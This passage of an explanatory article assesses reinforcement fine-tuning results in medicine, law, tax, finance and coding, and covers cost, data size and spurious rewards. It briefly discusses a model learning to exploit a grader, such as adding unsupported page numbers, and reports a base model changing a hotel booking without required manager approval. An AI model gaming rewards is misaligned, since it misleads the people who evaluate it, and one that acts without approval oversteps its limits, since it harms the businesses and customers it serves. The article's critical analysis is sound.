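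Ambience described its test in more detail than most customers did. At least four expert clinicians agreed on the codes for each visit, and 18 board-certified physicians provided the human baseline. The grader compared the model's codes with the experts' codes as text and used the F1 score as the reward. The model was trained on the same measure later used to evaluate it, but this is less of a concern than it would be with a model grader because the experts supplied the answers.

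Even experts often disagree about the codes. In *Cracking the Medical Code*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ambience's head of engineering, Brendan Fortuner, said the company had measured agreement among its expert annotators at only about 80–85% F1. He treats that as the practical ceiling. Training closed roughly 40% of the gap between the original o3-mini's score and that ceiling. The physicians' 0.45 is also less surprising against a maximum of 0.85 than against 1.

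The physicians' score measures only a first draft of the codes. Ben Shahshahani, chief AI officer of the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group that uses Ambience's software, said in the same interview that professional coders finalize the codes before the hospital sends a claim to the insurer. When the host asked how much accuracy those coders add, Fortuner said this was hard to know, partly because they work from the doctor's notes rather than a transcript. Ambience also chose complex cases for the test, so physicians may do better on routine ones. A hospital considering the software would learn more from comparing denied claims before and after adopting it.

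Ambience Healthcare lists the OpenAI Startup Fund among its backers, so both organizations that published the result had a financial interest in it.

Ambience later trained a model that could use tools to narrow down the codes. Zi and Hang report that its F1 rose by 5 points and its average response time fell by 18%. They give no starting score, so the 5 points can't be added to the earlier 0.57. The smaller gain may mean that the newer base model was already better at coding, or that experts disagree on the remaining cases. The faster responses could matter more to a doctor waiting for suggestions between patients.

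### Legal research and document review

Harvey trained a model to copy, word for word, the passages in long legal documents that help answer a question. Its score rose from 0.563 to 0.6765, which OpenAI rounds to a 20% increase. OpenAI doesn't name the base model or give the number of documents in the test.

OpenAI published the code for Harvey's grader. For each passage in the reference answer, the grader finds the most similar passage that the model returned and gives the pair a text-similarity score between 0 and 1. It averages these scores to get recall. It calculates precision in the same way, but matches each of the model's passages to the closest reference passage, and then combines the two averages with the F1 formula.

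Almost any two English sentences have many letters in the same order, so even an irrelevant passage earns some credit. The model may therefore have found fewer than two-thirds of the right passages, even though it scored 0.6765.

The grader also returns 0 whenever the reference answer contains no passages. Harvey instructs the model to return an empty list if nothing in the document is relevant, but a model that correctly does so gets the same score as one that quotes five irrelevant clauses. Any such documents in the training data would not have taught the model when to return an empty list. This case is important for a lawyer checking a contract for a clause that isn't there, but the published score can't measure how the trained model handles it.

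OpenAI reports that Harvey's trained model won or tied 93% of comparisons with GPT-4o. Because this figure combines wins and ties, the model could have won 80% of the comparisons or only 10%. Harvey described the performance as comparable or superior, with faster responses. VentureBeat summarized it as matching GPT-4o, so the speed may have been a more important benefit than any improvement in quality.

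Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and an AI assistant called CoCounsel, was already using OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning on o1-mini in December 2024. By 2025 it had run preliminary tests on three CoCounsel tasks: answering questions about documents, comparing contracts and writing summaries. A language model judged the outputs, and the trained model consistently beat o3-mini and o1. OpenAI doesn't say whether lawyers checked the judgments, or whether the same judge supplied the reward during training.

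By 2026 Thomson Reuters had chosen a much more ambitious approach. Drawing on an interview with Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple low-rank adaptation. These models improved on the tasks they were trained for but got worse at others. Lorica gives no scores and doesn't say whether the training was supervised or reinforcement-based, so this account is a warning about narrow fine-tuning in general and not a measurement of OpenAI's service.

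The company then took an open-weight Qwen model and trained it further, first on 200 billion tokens that included legal, regulatory and news material, and then in several more stages. The resulting model, Thomson, now handles about 5 to 10% of CoCounsel's model use. It mainly reviews large collections of documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. CoCounsel still uses Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models for other work.

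The final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million that Hron estimates for the whole two-year effort, including staff and infrastructure. About 30 scientists and engineers worked on it, and Thomson Reuters could call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Most law firms couldn't copy the whole approach, but they could copy the company's use of tests that detect when a model improves at law while getting worse elsewhere.

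### Tax and finance

Accordance builds software for tax and audit firms. It reported a 38.89% improvement over base models on tax analysis, which others have rounded to 39% or 40%. Without a starting score, the figure could describe very different results. A relative gain of 38.89% could be a rise from 18% to 25% (7 points), from 36% to 50% (14 points) or from 54% to 75% (21 points).

The published rubric divides one question about a company with four owners into 12 items worth a total of 1 point. Allocating the year's income correctly among the owners earns 0.15, for example, and calculating one owner's gain on a sale of shares as $223,720 earns 0.1. The model gets credit for partial progress on a long calculation, even though a single error could make a tax return wrong. A higher average score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more fully correct answers, although VentureBeat reported the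 result as an improvement in accuracy.

Accordance also claims that its models beat all other leading models on benchmarks including TaxBench, and that tax professionals judged their reasoning to be expert-level. OpenAI's account doesn't include benchmark scores, the number of professionals who took part, or whether they knew which answers came from the trained model. Accordance worked on the project with OpenAI and in-house tax experts, and a smaller customer might not have access to either.

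Newer models could easily have changed the comparison. Blue J, another tax software company, told OpenAI that it got a fourfold improvement by replacing GPT-4o with o1. Blue J didn't publish its starting score either, so the two claims can't be compared. But a firm that had spent months fine-tuning GPT-4o for the same task might have gotten better results by waiting for o1.

Rogo builds an AI agent that collects financial information from several sources and answers questions with citations. Zi and Hang report that training produced a 21% improvement in "evidence-grounded attribution", roughly how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and "materially lower hallucination rates". This finance result is the hardest to assess because they give no starting score, test size or hallucination rate, and don't say whether the 21% is relative. The results of OpenAI's own exercise on FinQA, a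 public benchmark of questions about financial reports, do include a starting score, with the validation score rising from 0.53 to 0.65.

Rogo's reward came from a model grader whose instructions reflected experts' standards. If the same grader produced the 21% figure, part of the gain could come from the model learning what that grader scores highly. For example, if the grader tends to accept any claim followed by a page number, training would encourage the model to add page numbers, and the attribution score would rise even if the pages didn't support the claims. Rogo could test for this by having analysts check 100 citations from each model against their sources, without telling them which model wrote which answer.

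### Coding results for contrast

Coding results should be easier to trust because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Runloop, which provides testing environments for coding agents, trained o3-mini to write programs that use the payment company Stripe's software and reported an average improvement of 12% in total reward. That reward combines correct code with correct formatting, so the 12% doesn't show how much the code itself improved.

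The grader OpenAI published for this task can rank a badly formatted answer above a better one. A perfectly formatted answer earns 0.5 for its formatting and up to 0.5 more for passing the code checks. But if there is stray text between the model's plan and its code, the grader gives the answer 0.8 without checking the code, so a higher total reward could come from worse programs. Runloop also saw improvements of more than 8% on tests with and without Stripe's documentation in the prompt. The share of programs that passed the code checks would have been more informative than any of these figures.

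Milo, a family scheduling app, reported that its average correctness score rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and its score on the hardest cases rose from 0.46 to 0.71. VentureBeat reported only the 25-point gain on the hardest cases. Parents may well notice that improvement most, but buyers who expect the same gain on all cases would be disappointed.

Tools can change the baseline against which a fine-tuned model is compared. Lorica reports that models using retrieval alone passed 11% of the internal coding tests at C3 AI, which sells software to large companies. With agents and tools, leading models passed about 60%. If a fine-tuned model passed 66%, its score would be six times the first baseline but only 10% higher, in relative terms, than the second.

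Independent comparisons are also rare in these fields. TensorZero's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* covered data extraction, coding and customer service, and found that RFT gave mixed results and cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning.

### Amazon's 66%

When AWS announced its Bedrock service, it claimed that reinforcement fine-tuning gives "66% accuracy gains on average over base models". The announcement doesn't fully answer any of the six questions.

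The 66% is probably a relative gain. If so, the base model must have scored about 60% or lower on at least some of the tasks, because a 66% gain would take any higher score past 100%. If AWS meant percentage points, the average starting score was at most 34%.

An average of relative gains can also depend heavily on one task. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 77% on four tasks, a relative gain of 10% on each, and from 5% to 19.5% on a fifth, a relative gain of 290%, the average relative gain is 66%. The average improvement is only 8.5 percentage points, and the model still fails about four times out of five on the fifth task, which contributed most to the 66% figure.

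AWS doesn't list the tasks included in its average. It recommends the service for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and for more subjective work, such as chatbot conversations. For the subjective tasks, it would be important to know how often people agreed on the better answer and whether the AI judge that supplied the reward also measured the improvement. AWS's claim refers to "base models", although Bedrock's service supported only Nova 2 Lite at launch. AWS gives no prompts for the untrained model and no scores for larger models, so readers can't check its suggestion that customers can switch to a smaller model and keep quality high.

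A customer can get a more useful figure by testing on a few hundred of its own cases, which it should keep out of training. It should run them first on Nova 2 Lite with its existing prompt, then on Nova 2 Lite with the best prompt its staff can write, and then on the strongest current model it can afford. If the strongest model scores well enough at an acceptable price, the customer doesn't need to fine-tune. Otherwise, it can run the same cases on the fine-tuned model and compare all four scores.

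## Deciding whether a task suits reinforcement fine-tuning

A task suits reinforcement fine-tuning when independent experts agree on the answer, a grader can score it, the base model gets it right some of the time, and guessing rarely works. A customer can check all four before paying for training. Microsoft recommends first running the base model on 10 to 100 examples and trying different system prompts to find its best score without training. If a better prompt solves the problem, the customer can skip the training.

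Suppose an insurer wants a model to read a home insurance policy and a claim, then decide whether the policy covers the damage.

### Expert agreement and a workable grader

OpenAI says experts should work independently, with only the instructions and information the model will have. An insurer, for example, could give 50 past claims to two adjusters and compare their decisions. If they agree on only 35, the reference answers for the other 15 depend on who wrote them. Training may then reward "covered" for one burst pipe and "not covered" for another just like it, which would keep the model from learning a consistent rule.

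A high agreement rate can be misleading when one answer is very common. Two adjusters who each approve 90% of claims would agree on 82% of them even if they chose which ones to reject at random (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Checking agreement on the rejected claims separately helps reveal this problem.

When experts disagree, OpenAI suggests rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task into clearer parts. If one adjuster assumed that a leak was sudden and the other that it was gradual, the prompt may need the plumber's report. If they interpret the word "sudden" differently, the insurer needs to write a rule for interpreting it. The insurer could also split the task into finding the cause of the damage and then choosing the clause that applies. If the adjusters disagree only about causes, the insurer can state the cause in the prompt and train the model to choose the clause.

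The grader must score any answer without a person's help. A few lines of code can check a clause number or a payout, but not whether a rejection letter sounds sympathetic. A model grader might be able to judge sympathy, and the insurer could test it on letters its staff have already ranked. If no available grader can judge the answers, OpenAI advises against using reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft also advises against using it for style and tone, and recommends prompting or supervised fine-tuning instead.

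### How often the base model succeeds

Training needs groups of answers with different scores, so with pass-or-fail grading the chance of a useful group depends on p, the probability that the model passes a given prompt. For eight answers, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

Here p⁸ is the chance that all eight pass and (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that all eight fail.

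| Pass rate on the prompt | Chance of a mixed group | Groups sampled per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 13 |
| 5% | 34% | 3 |
| 10% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 8% | 13 |

The customer pays to generate and grade every group of answers, including groups that teach the model nothing. This hardly matters when the model already passes 99% of the time, because it has almost no room to improve. It matters more at a pass rate of 1%, where the model has a lot of room to improve but rarely produces a good answer to learn from.

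The pass rate has to be measured for each prompt, because an average doesn't show how many groups will be mixed, with both right and wrong answers. Suppose the model scores 50% on 100 claims. If it has an even chance on every claim, about 99 of the 100 groups will be mixed. If it always gets the same half of the claims right and the other half wrong, no groups will be mixed.

Something similar happened with *slmsql grpo v2*, a model that writes database queries. According to its model card, an earlier version already answered about 82% of its training questions correctly. If the pass rate had been the same for every question, about 20% of groups of eight answers would have given no signal, or 45% of groups of four. In fact, about 70% of groups gave no signal, because the model had already mastered many of the questions.

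The insurer should therefore sample eight answers to each of its 50 test claims and count how many claims get both right and wrong answers. If most claims get eight right answers, the insurer needs either harder claims or no training. If most get eight wrong answers, it should check whether the prompt is missing information before attributing the failures to the model.

A Microsoft team used this kind of filter to train an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on customer service and office tasks. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the team ran the base model on each candidate task several times and kept 187 that had both successes and failures. After 50 training steps, the model's single-attempt success rate on a separate 507-task benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

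Reliability improved more, with the model passing 107 tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, a change that requires a manager's approval. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, while the trained model left the booking alone in all 20. A business may value that consistency more than the nine-point rise in the average.

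### Tasks the model never solves

The number of ThinkingBox tasks that the model solved at least once in 20 attempts fell slightly after training, from 453 to 446. Training made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, but didn't extend the range of tasks it could do.

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Noukhovitch divided 30 competition questions by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the easiest group, which the model had initially solved 22.7% of the time. After training, the model still did not solve most of the questions it had failed in all 32 initial attempts.

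A customer with a task like this can add easier versions of it to the training data. Prakash and Buvanesh studied a task that their base model never solved. Giving partial credit for progress and making two other changes to the training method didn't help, but mixing in easier examples did. Very easy examples weren't enough on their own, but using all the available easier examples worked well, so customers don't have to find the perfect difficulty. The insurer could include claims with one cause and one relevant clause alongside claims that involve several exclusions.

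Another option is to include part of the solution in the prompt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) proposes training first on a broad range of mathematics problems and then on hard ones with partial solutions as hints. The insurer could name the right section of the policy and ask the model to find the clause. The insurer would still need to test the model without hints, since real claims won't include them.

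### Why room for improvement isn't enough

A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, found that room for improvement alone didn't make reinforcement learning worthwhile. It applied GRPO after supervised fine-tuning and compared results at controlled levels of difficulty on ABO, a public dataset. The task was structured generation, or producing output in a fixed format.

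The arithmetic above suggests one reason. A model that scores 40% could gain up to 60 points, but if those points depend on prompts it never solves, training has no successful answers to reinforce.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, provides more detailed evidence. The researchers built a small model and controlled all of its training data, so they knew which problems were new to it. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *The RL Training Recipe*, they used synthetic mathematics problems and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations.

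The summary *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay* reports that reinforcement learning increased the share of problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts only when the model had room to improve and the new training problems were at the edge of its ability. On problems like those in its original training, the model became more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but that share did not rise. The model had 100 million weights, far fewer than any commercial reasoning model, so the exact boundaries may not apply to larger models.

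Mixed groups don't guarantee success either. When the first attempt to train the database model failed, its developer sampled eight answers to each of 1,367 new questions. The model failed 502 questions every time and passed 184 every time. The developer then trained it on the 494 questions with pass rates between 20% and 80%, which should have provided plenty of signal, but the model didn't improve. This is only one developer's experiment, but it is a good reason to start with a small paid run even when a task passes every test.

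### Answers the model can guess

The insurer's original question has only two answers, "covered" and "not covered", so a model can be right half the time by guessing at random. Its groups of eight would then contain both right and wrong answers 99% of the time, which would look ideal in the table above, but training would be reinforcing lucky guesses.

Suppose the model works out the answer properly in 20% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. With two possible answers, it is right 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and two-thirds of its right answers are lucky guesses. The grader rewards all the right answers equally, so good reasoning has only a small advantage over guessing.

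If the insurer asks the model to pick the deciding clause from a list of 20, a guess is right only 5% of the time. The model's overall score falls to 24%, but only one in six of its right answers is now a lucky guess. About 89% of groups of eight answers would still contain both right and wrong ones, so the insurer loses little of the training signal, and the signal is much more accurate.

OpenAI recommends the same kind of change, by dividing broad classes into subclasses or replacing multiple choice with a short open-ended answer. It also warns about datasets dominated by one label. If 90% of the insurer's training claims are covered, a model can get an average reward of 0.9 by approving every claim. The insurer can balance the two outcomes in its training data or give the rarer one more weight.

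### When supervised fine-tuning is a better choice

Reinforcement fine-tuning has the clearest advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Predibase's *How Reinforcement Learning Beats Supervised Fine-Tuning When Data is Scarce* gives the example of translating Java programs into Python. A company may have no Python versions to train a model on, but it can run each attempted translation and see whether the output matches the original program's.

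*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) tested several explanations for why reinforcement learning can beat imitation. The best supported was that a simple checker is easy to learn from data, and training then needs to consider only the models that would satisfy it, which reduces the amount of data needed. The checkers in the paper were models trained on people's preferences, while most customers write their own, but the reasoning seems to apply to both.

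Supervised fine-tuning is better than reinforcement fine-tuning at teaching a fact or rule that the model cannot work out. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs Reinforcement Learning*, Sarı trained a 14-billion-parameter model to make credit decisions under a rule for VIP customers that the prompts never mentioned. The original model scored 34%, compared with 43% after reinforcement learning with GRPO and 88% after supervised fine-tuning. The supervised examples showed the model the right decision in each case, whereas under GRPO it had to find those decisions by trial and error. A company that knows its rule could also write it in the prompt.

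Supervised fine-tuning can be used first, to get the model to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement fine-tuning second. In the blog post *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules*, mikkeyboi describes teaching Microsoft's Phi-4 model a custom list of equipment tags. After supervised training on about 5,000 synthetic examples, the model could recite the list. But when asked about equipment that wasn't on the list, it often invented a tag, and declined to answer only 60% of the time. Adding reinforcement training with GRPO raised that figure to 86.7%.

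### TensorZero's comparison

TensorZero compared the two methods on three public benchmarks in 2025. The first tested finding the names of people, organizations and places in text. In the second, an agent had to complete programming and system administration tasks in a computer terminal, and in the third, it had to handle retail customer service requests. For each task, the company trained o4-mini with a model grader.

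| Task | Data used for RFT | Cost of RFT | Estimated cost on all data | Result of RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity extraction | 10 examples | $65.07 | $134.35 | Better than the base model |
| Terminal tasks | 17 model calls from 2 conversations | $168.57 | $400.95 | Better than the base model |
| Customer service | 23 model calls from 2 conversations | $201.85 | $10,591.23 | Worse than the base model |

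Supervised fine-tuning cost $0.09 on the same ten extraction examples and $0.41 on all 127 available examples. The run on 127 examples gave better results than the reinforcement run, which cost $65.07. A customer with plenty of labelled examples of a simple task would therefore have little reason to pay for reinforcement fine-tuning.

In customer service, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement fine-tuning, but the terminal tasks gave the opposite result. Supervised fine-tuning cost $0.70 on the same data and $3.29 on the full dataset, and both runs made the model worse. The terminal tasks fit the conditions for reinforcement fine-tuning well because they require many steps and automated tests check the final result.

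TensorZero used o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning and GPT-4.1 mini for supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the base model. The supervised extraction model was 11 times cheaper to use and three times faster, but much of that difference is probably because GPT-4.1 mini doesn't write out a long chain of thought.

The customer service result is also hard to interpret because the training set had only two conversations. The grader also scored each reply separately against one from a successful conversation, so a high reward didn't necessarily mean the whole request had ended well. TensorZero wanted to investigate the drop but decided that more experiments would cost too much.

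TensorZero makes open-source software for both kinds of training, and the article includes instructions for using it. TensorZero therefore has an interest in promoting fine-tuning, but not in favoring either method. If anything, the article goes against that interest by concluding that reinforcement fine-tuning was not yet worth the price for most uses.

In TensorZero's experiment, OpenAI's automatic screening also rejected several random samples of the public benchmark data, including ordinary newspaper text, for reinforcement fine-tuning, even though OpenAI accepted the same data for supervised fine-tuning. TensorZero had to keep drawing new samples and couldn't have trained on the full datasets. A customer whose cases mention injuries or crimes, as many insurance claims do, should test the screening with a very small job before preparing thousands of examples.

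### What a run costs

OpenAI charged $100 per hour to train o4-mini, plus the cost of any tokens a model grader used. It billed only for the core training loop, not for time spent in queues, checking data or running safety tests.

At that rate, the step in OpenAI's published log, which took 629 seconds for about 500 rollouts, would cost about $17.50, or about 3.5 cents per rollout. If all 20 steps took that long, the job would cost about $350, or about $400 if OpenAI also charged for evaluation time. If the model passes each prompt only 5% of the time and the service samples eight answers per prompt, only a third of the groups are useful, and each useful rollout costs about 10 cents.

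Grading made up almost a quarter of TensorZero's bills. TensorZero used o4-mini as its grader, which cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A grader written in code has no token charge, but a slow one can lengthen the run.

The number of training steps is the number of examples times the number of passes through them, divided by the batch size. TensorZero used this to estimate the cost of training on the full customer service dataset. One pass through 3,866 examples in batches of eight takes 483 steps. At 7.91 minutes per step, that is about 64 hours, or almost $6,400, and grading would add more than $4,200. The estimate assumes that a step takes no longer than it did in the small run, which used batches of four, so the actual cost could well be higher.

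According to Microsoft's documentation, its service automatically pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job, but a resumed job has no further cost limit. At TensorZero's estimated prices, the customer service job would pause a little less than halfway through. Customers who choose Microsoft's "Global Training" option pay lower rates to train o4-mini. Microsoft has made GPT-5 training generally available, but only by invitation.

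Training an open-weight model can be much cheaper, as in the $50 Llama version of OpenAI's gene demonstration. To compare a quote with OpenAI's old price, a customer can use the same log, in which $17.50 paid for about 1.7 million generated tokens, or roughly $10 per million. The quote should cover generating the answers, updating the weights and grading, since a provider can charge little for one and a lot for another.

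Testing the base model costs very little by comparison. Generating eight answers of about 3,400 tokens each for each of the insurer's 50 claims would cost about $6 at the o4-mini output price that TensorZero paid. The adjusters' time would cost far more. If each claim takes ten minutes, two adjusters who each decide all 50 would spend almost 17 hours in total.

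## How many examples are needed

A few dozen examples can show whether reinforcement fine-tuning helps with a task, but they are probably too few to get the best result on a varied task. OpenAI advises testing with several dozen to a few hundred examples before investing in a large dataset. It also says that more data is better as long as the quality stays high, and that larger datasets allow larger batches, which tend to make training more stable. The service accepted up to 50,000 training examples.

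In AI Engineer's talk *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI's Hang said customers had succeeded with "literally only using, like, ten examples" and promised details in the case studies that followed, but the smallest dataset in those case studies had about 100. In the later talk, Hang and a colleague, Zi, again mentioned improvements with "10 or 100" examples. Neither talk includes the name of a task that improved with ten examples, its scores before and after, or the number of customers who tried ten and failed. TensorZero's run with ten examples beat its base model, but supervised fine-tuning on 127 examples also beat it, for 41 cents.

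### Why a few prompts can go far

A supervised fine-tuning customer with 100 examples has 100 texts for the model to copy. In reinforcement fine-tuning, 100 prompts with 8 answers to each and 10 passes give the customer:

$$100 \times 8 \times 10 = 8{,}000 \text{ scored attempts}$$

The model changes between passes, so its attempts on the tenth pass differ from those on the first, and the scores reflect its current mistakes.

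Not all of the 8,000 attempts are useful, since only groups with both right and wrong answers give a training signal. Few such groups are left once the model has mastered most of the prompts, so a small set of easy prompts may stop providing one after a few passes.

Experiments on mathematics support reusing prompts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often each problem was repeated. The results depended mainly on the number of training steps, not the number of distinct problems. This suggests that ten passes over 100 prompts could work about as well as one pass over 1,000.

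Repetition can also help when models learn by imitation. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs with the same number of updates and found that fewer examples, repeated more often, gave better scores on difficult reasoning tests. Fresh attempts therefore can't be the only reason models benefit from seeing the same problem many times.

But repetition can't add situations that the prompts leave out. If all of an insurer's 100 training claims concern burst pipes, the model will make 8,000 attempts at burst-pipe claims and none at theft claims. Random sampling helps, but it can miss rare cases. If an exclusion decides 1% of claims, the chance that 100 randomly chosen claims include no example of it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 claims, the chance is about 0.004%. The smaller subsets in the mathematics experiment kept the full set's mix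 of difficulty, so its result may not apply to a small dataset that represents the task badly.

### Cognition's file-selection model

The most informative customer case comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Before Devin edits a program, it searches the code and decides which files to change. Cognition used Agent RFT to improve this planning phase. Its dataset paired users' requests with the files those users had modified, so Cognition probably didn't need experts to write reference answers.

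The reward was the F1 score of the selected files, so the model lost points for missing files and for selecting unnecessary ones. Cognition ran each rollout on a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the code so that rollouts couldn't interfere with each other.

Cognition's model improved by five points after training on about 100 examples. Cognition then expanded the dataset to about 1,000 examples to cover more varied behavior, and the total improvement rose to ten points. This works out to about one point per 20 examples for the first 100 and one point per 180 for the next 900. The extra five points could still be worth a lot to a company whose users see the result every day.

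OpenAI's presenters don't give the starting score, the size of the test or the length of each run, and they don't say whether the points refer to F1. If both runs made the same number of passes over their data, the larger one had ten times as many scored attempts, so some of the extra gain may have come from longer training instead of more varied data.

The model also became faster. Before training, it took eight to ten steps to plan an edit, alternating between reasoning and tool calls. After training, it ran many searches at once and needed about four steps, so users waited less for the first edits. It is unclear from the talks whether 100 examples were enough to produce this change.

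Other customers' datasets were of similar sizes. Mako trained a model to write code for graphics chips with about 100 prompts. Qodo, which makes code review software, used about 1,000 questions and answers from eight code repositories, and the share of relevant facts its agent found rose six points, from 68% to 74%. Cognition gained ten points with about as many examples, so the number of examples alone is a poor predictor of the gain.

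### Training on a single example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open-weight model specialized in mathematics, on one problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

One of the two problems that worked best is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the final cube root. The reference answer was slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7, but correcting it made little difference.

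The method reduces the data needed but not the computing. Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight answers to each copy, for 1,024 attempts per training step. Each of the two best problems gave its highest score after about 1,900 steps, or almost two million attempts. That many attempts would cost almost $70,000 at the 3.5 cents each implied by OpenAI's published log. By the end of training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, although its answers to the test problems were still readable and accurate.

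To find good examples, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during training, which a customer with only one example couldn't do. Randomly chosen problems also worked. Training on 16 of them raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average across six benchmarks from 22.4% to 40.2%, compared with 42.8% after training on the full set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single problem designed to combine skills from several subjects gave better results than training on larger datasets across a range of reasoning tests.

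About 27 of the 40 points gained on MATH-500 didn't depend on grading the example's answer. Wang and colleagues tried training that only encouraged more varied output, without rewarding correct answers, and the model still reached 63.4%, compared with 75.6% when they added the correct-answer reward. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word instead of giving a final answer, and fixing such problems can raise the score a lot.

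Other models improved less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500 with one example. For a small model that had already learned to write long chains of thought, the average gain across six benchmarks was 6.9 points with one example, 9.4 with four and 10.5 with 16. Training on the full set had a clearer advantage for this model than for the others. This experiment is the most relevant to customers of hosted services, who usually start with a model that can already reason and format its answers.

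### Random rewards and leaked test questions

A model can improve after training on a few examples without learning from those examples and their scores. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measuring the change on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| One example with a correct answer | 26.0 |
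| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random scores | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Training on one correct example also often failed to help models outside the Qwen family.

Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability. The limit stops a token at 10% from rising past 12%, but lets a token at 90% reach 100%. Random scores push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit holds back increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so over many steps the model's existing tendencies grow stronger.

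Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of answers before training and more than 90% afterward, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without, so encouraging the use of code could raise the score even when the reward contained no information.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards may instead have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers to test questions, many of which it had almost certainly seen during its original training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both scored zero.

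Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards improved Qwen's scores steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that the chat format used in many tests had lowered the untrained model's score, which made later gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*.

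Leaked questions can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, one taken from slightly later in its original training, on exactly the same answers and random scores. In one set of 16 runs, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7, so what the model had learned before fine-tuning clearly mattered.

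The runs also varied widely. The later version started at 13.5% and reached 57.0% in its best run, a gain more than three times the average. Wu and colleagues had found training with random rewards unstable, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards harm more accurate models less because these models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, says the question remains open because studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

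A customer can test for the same effect by repeating a small training job with a grader that returns 0 or 1 at random. If the model improves almost as much as it did with the real grader, the gains from the real grader probably came from better formatting or behaviors the model already had. A better prompt may then achieve the same result for less money. Private test cases that have never been on the internet are also better than a public benchmark.

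### Does training add ability or bring it out?

A handful of examples is more likely to be enough if the model already has the ability it needs and training only makes it use that ability more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is mostly what happens. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p:

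$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on only 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on single attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Training had made the model more reliable on some problems but less likely to solve others.

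A model with 128 attempts may guess the right answer, so some studies also checked the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and the trained models stayed ahead of the original models for up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had earlier checked some reasoning by hand and found that, of 25 hard school-level problems the original model solved occasionally, it had used sound reasoning at least once on 24, so guessing doesn't explain its success on those.

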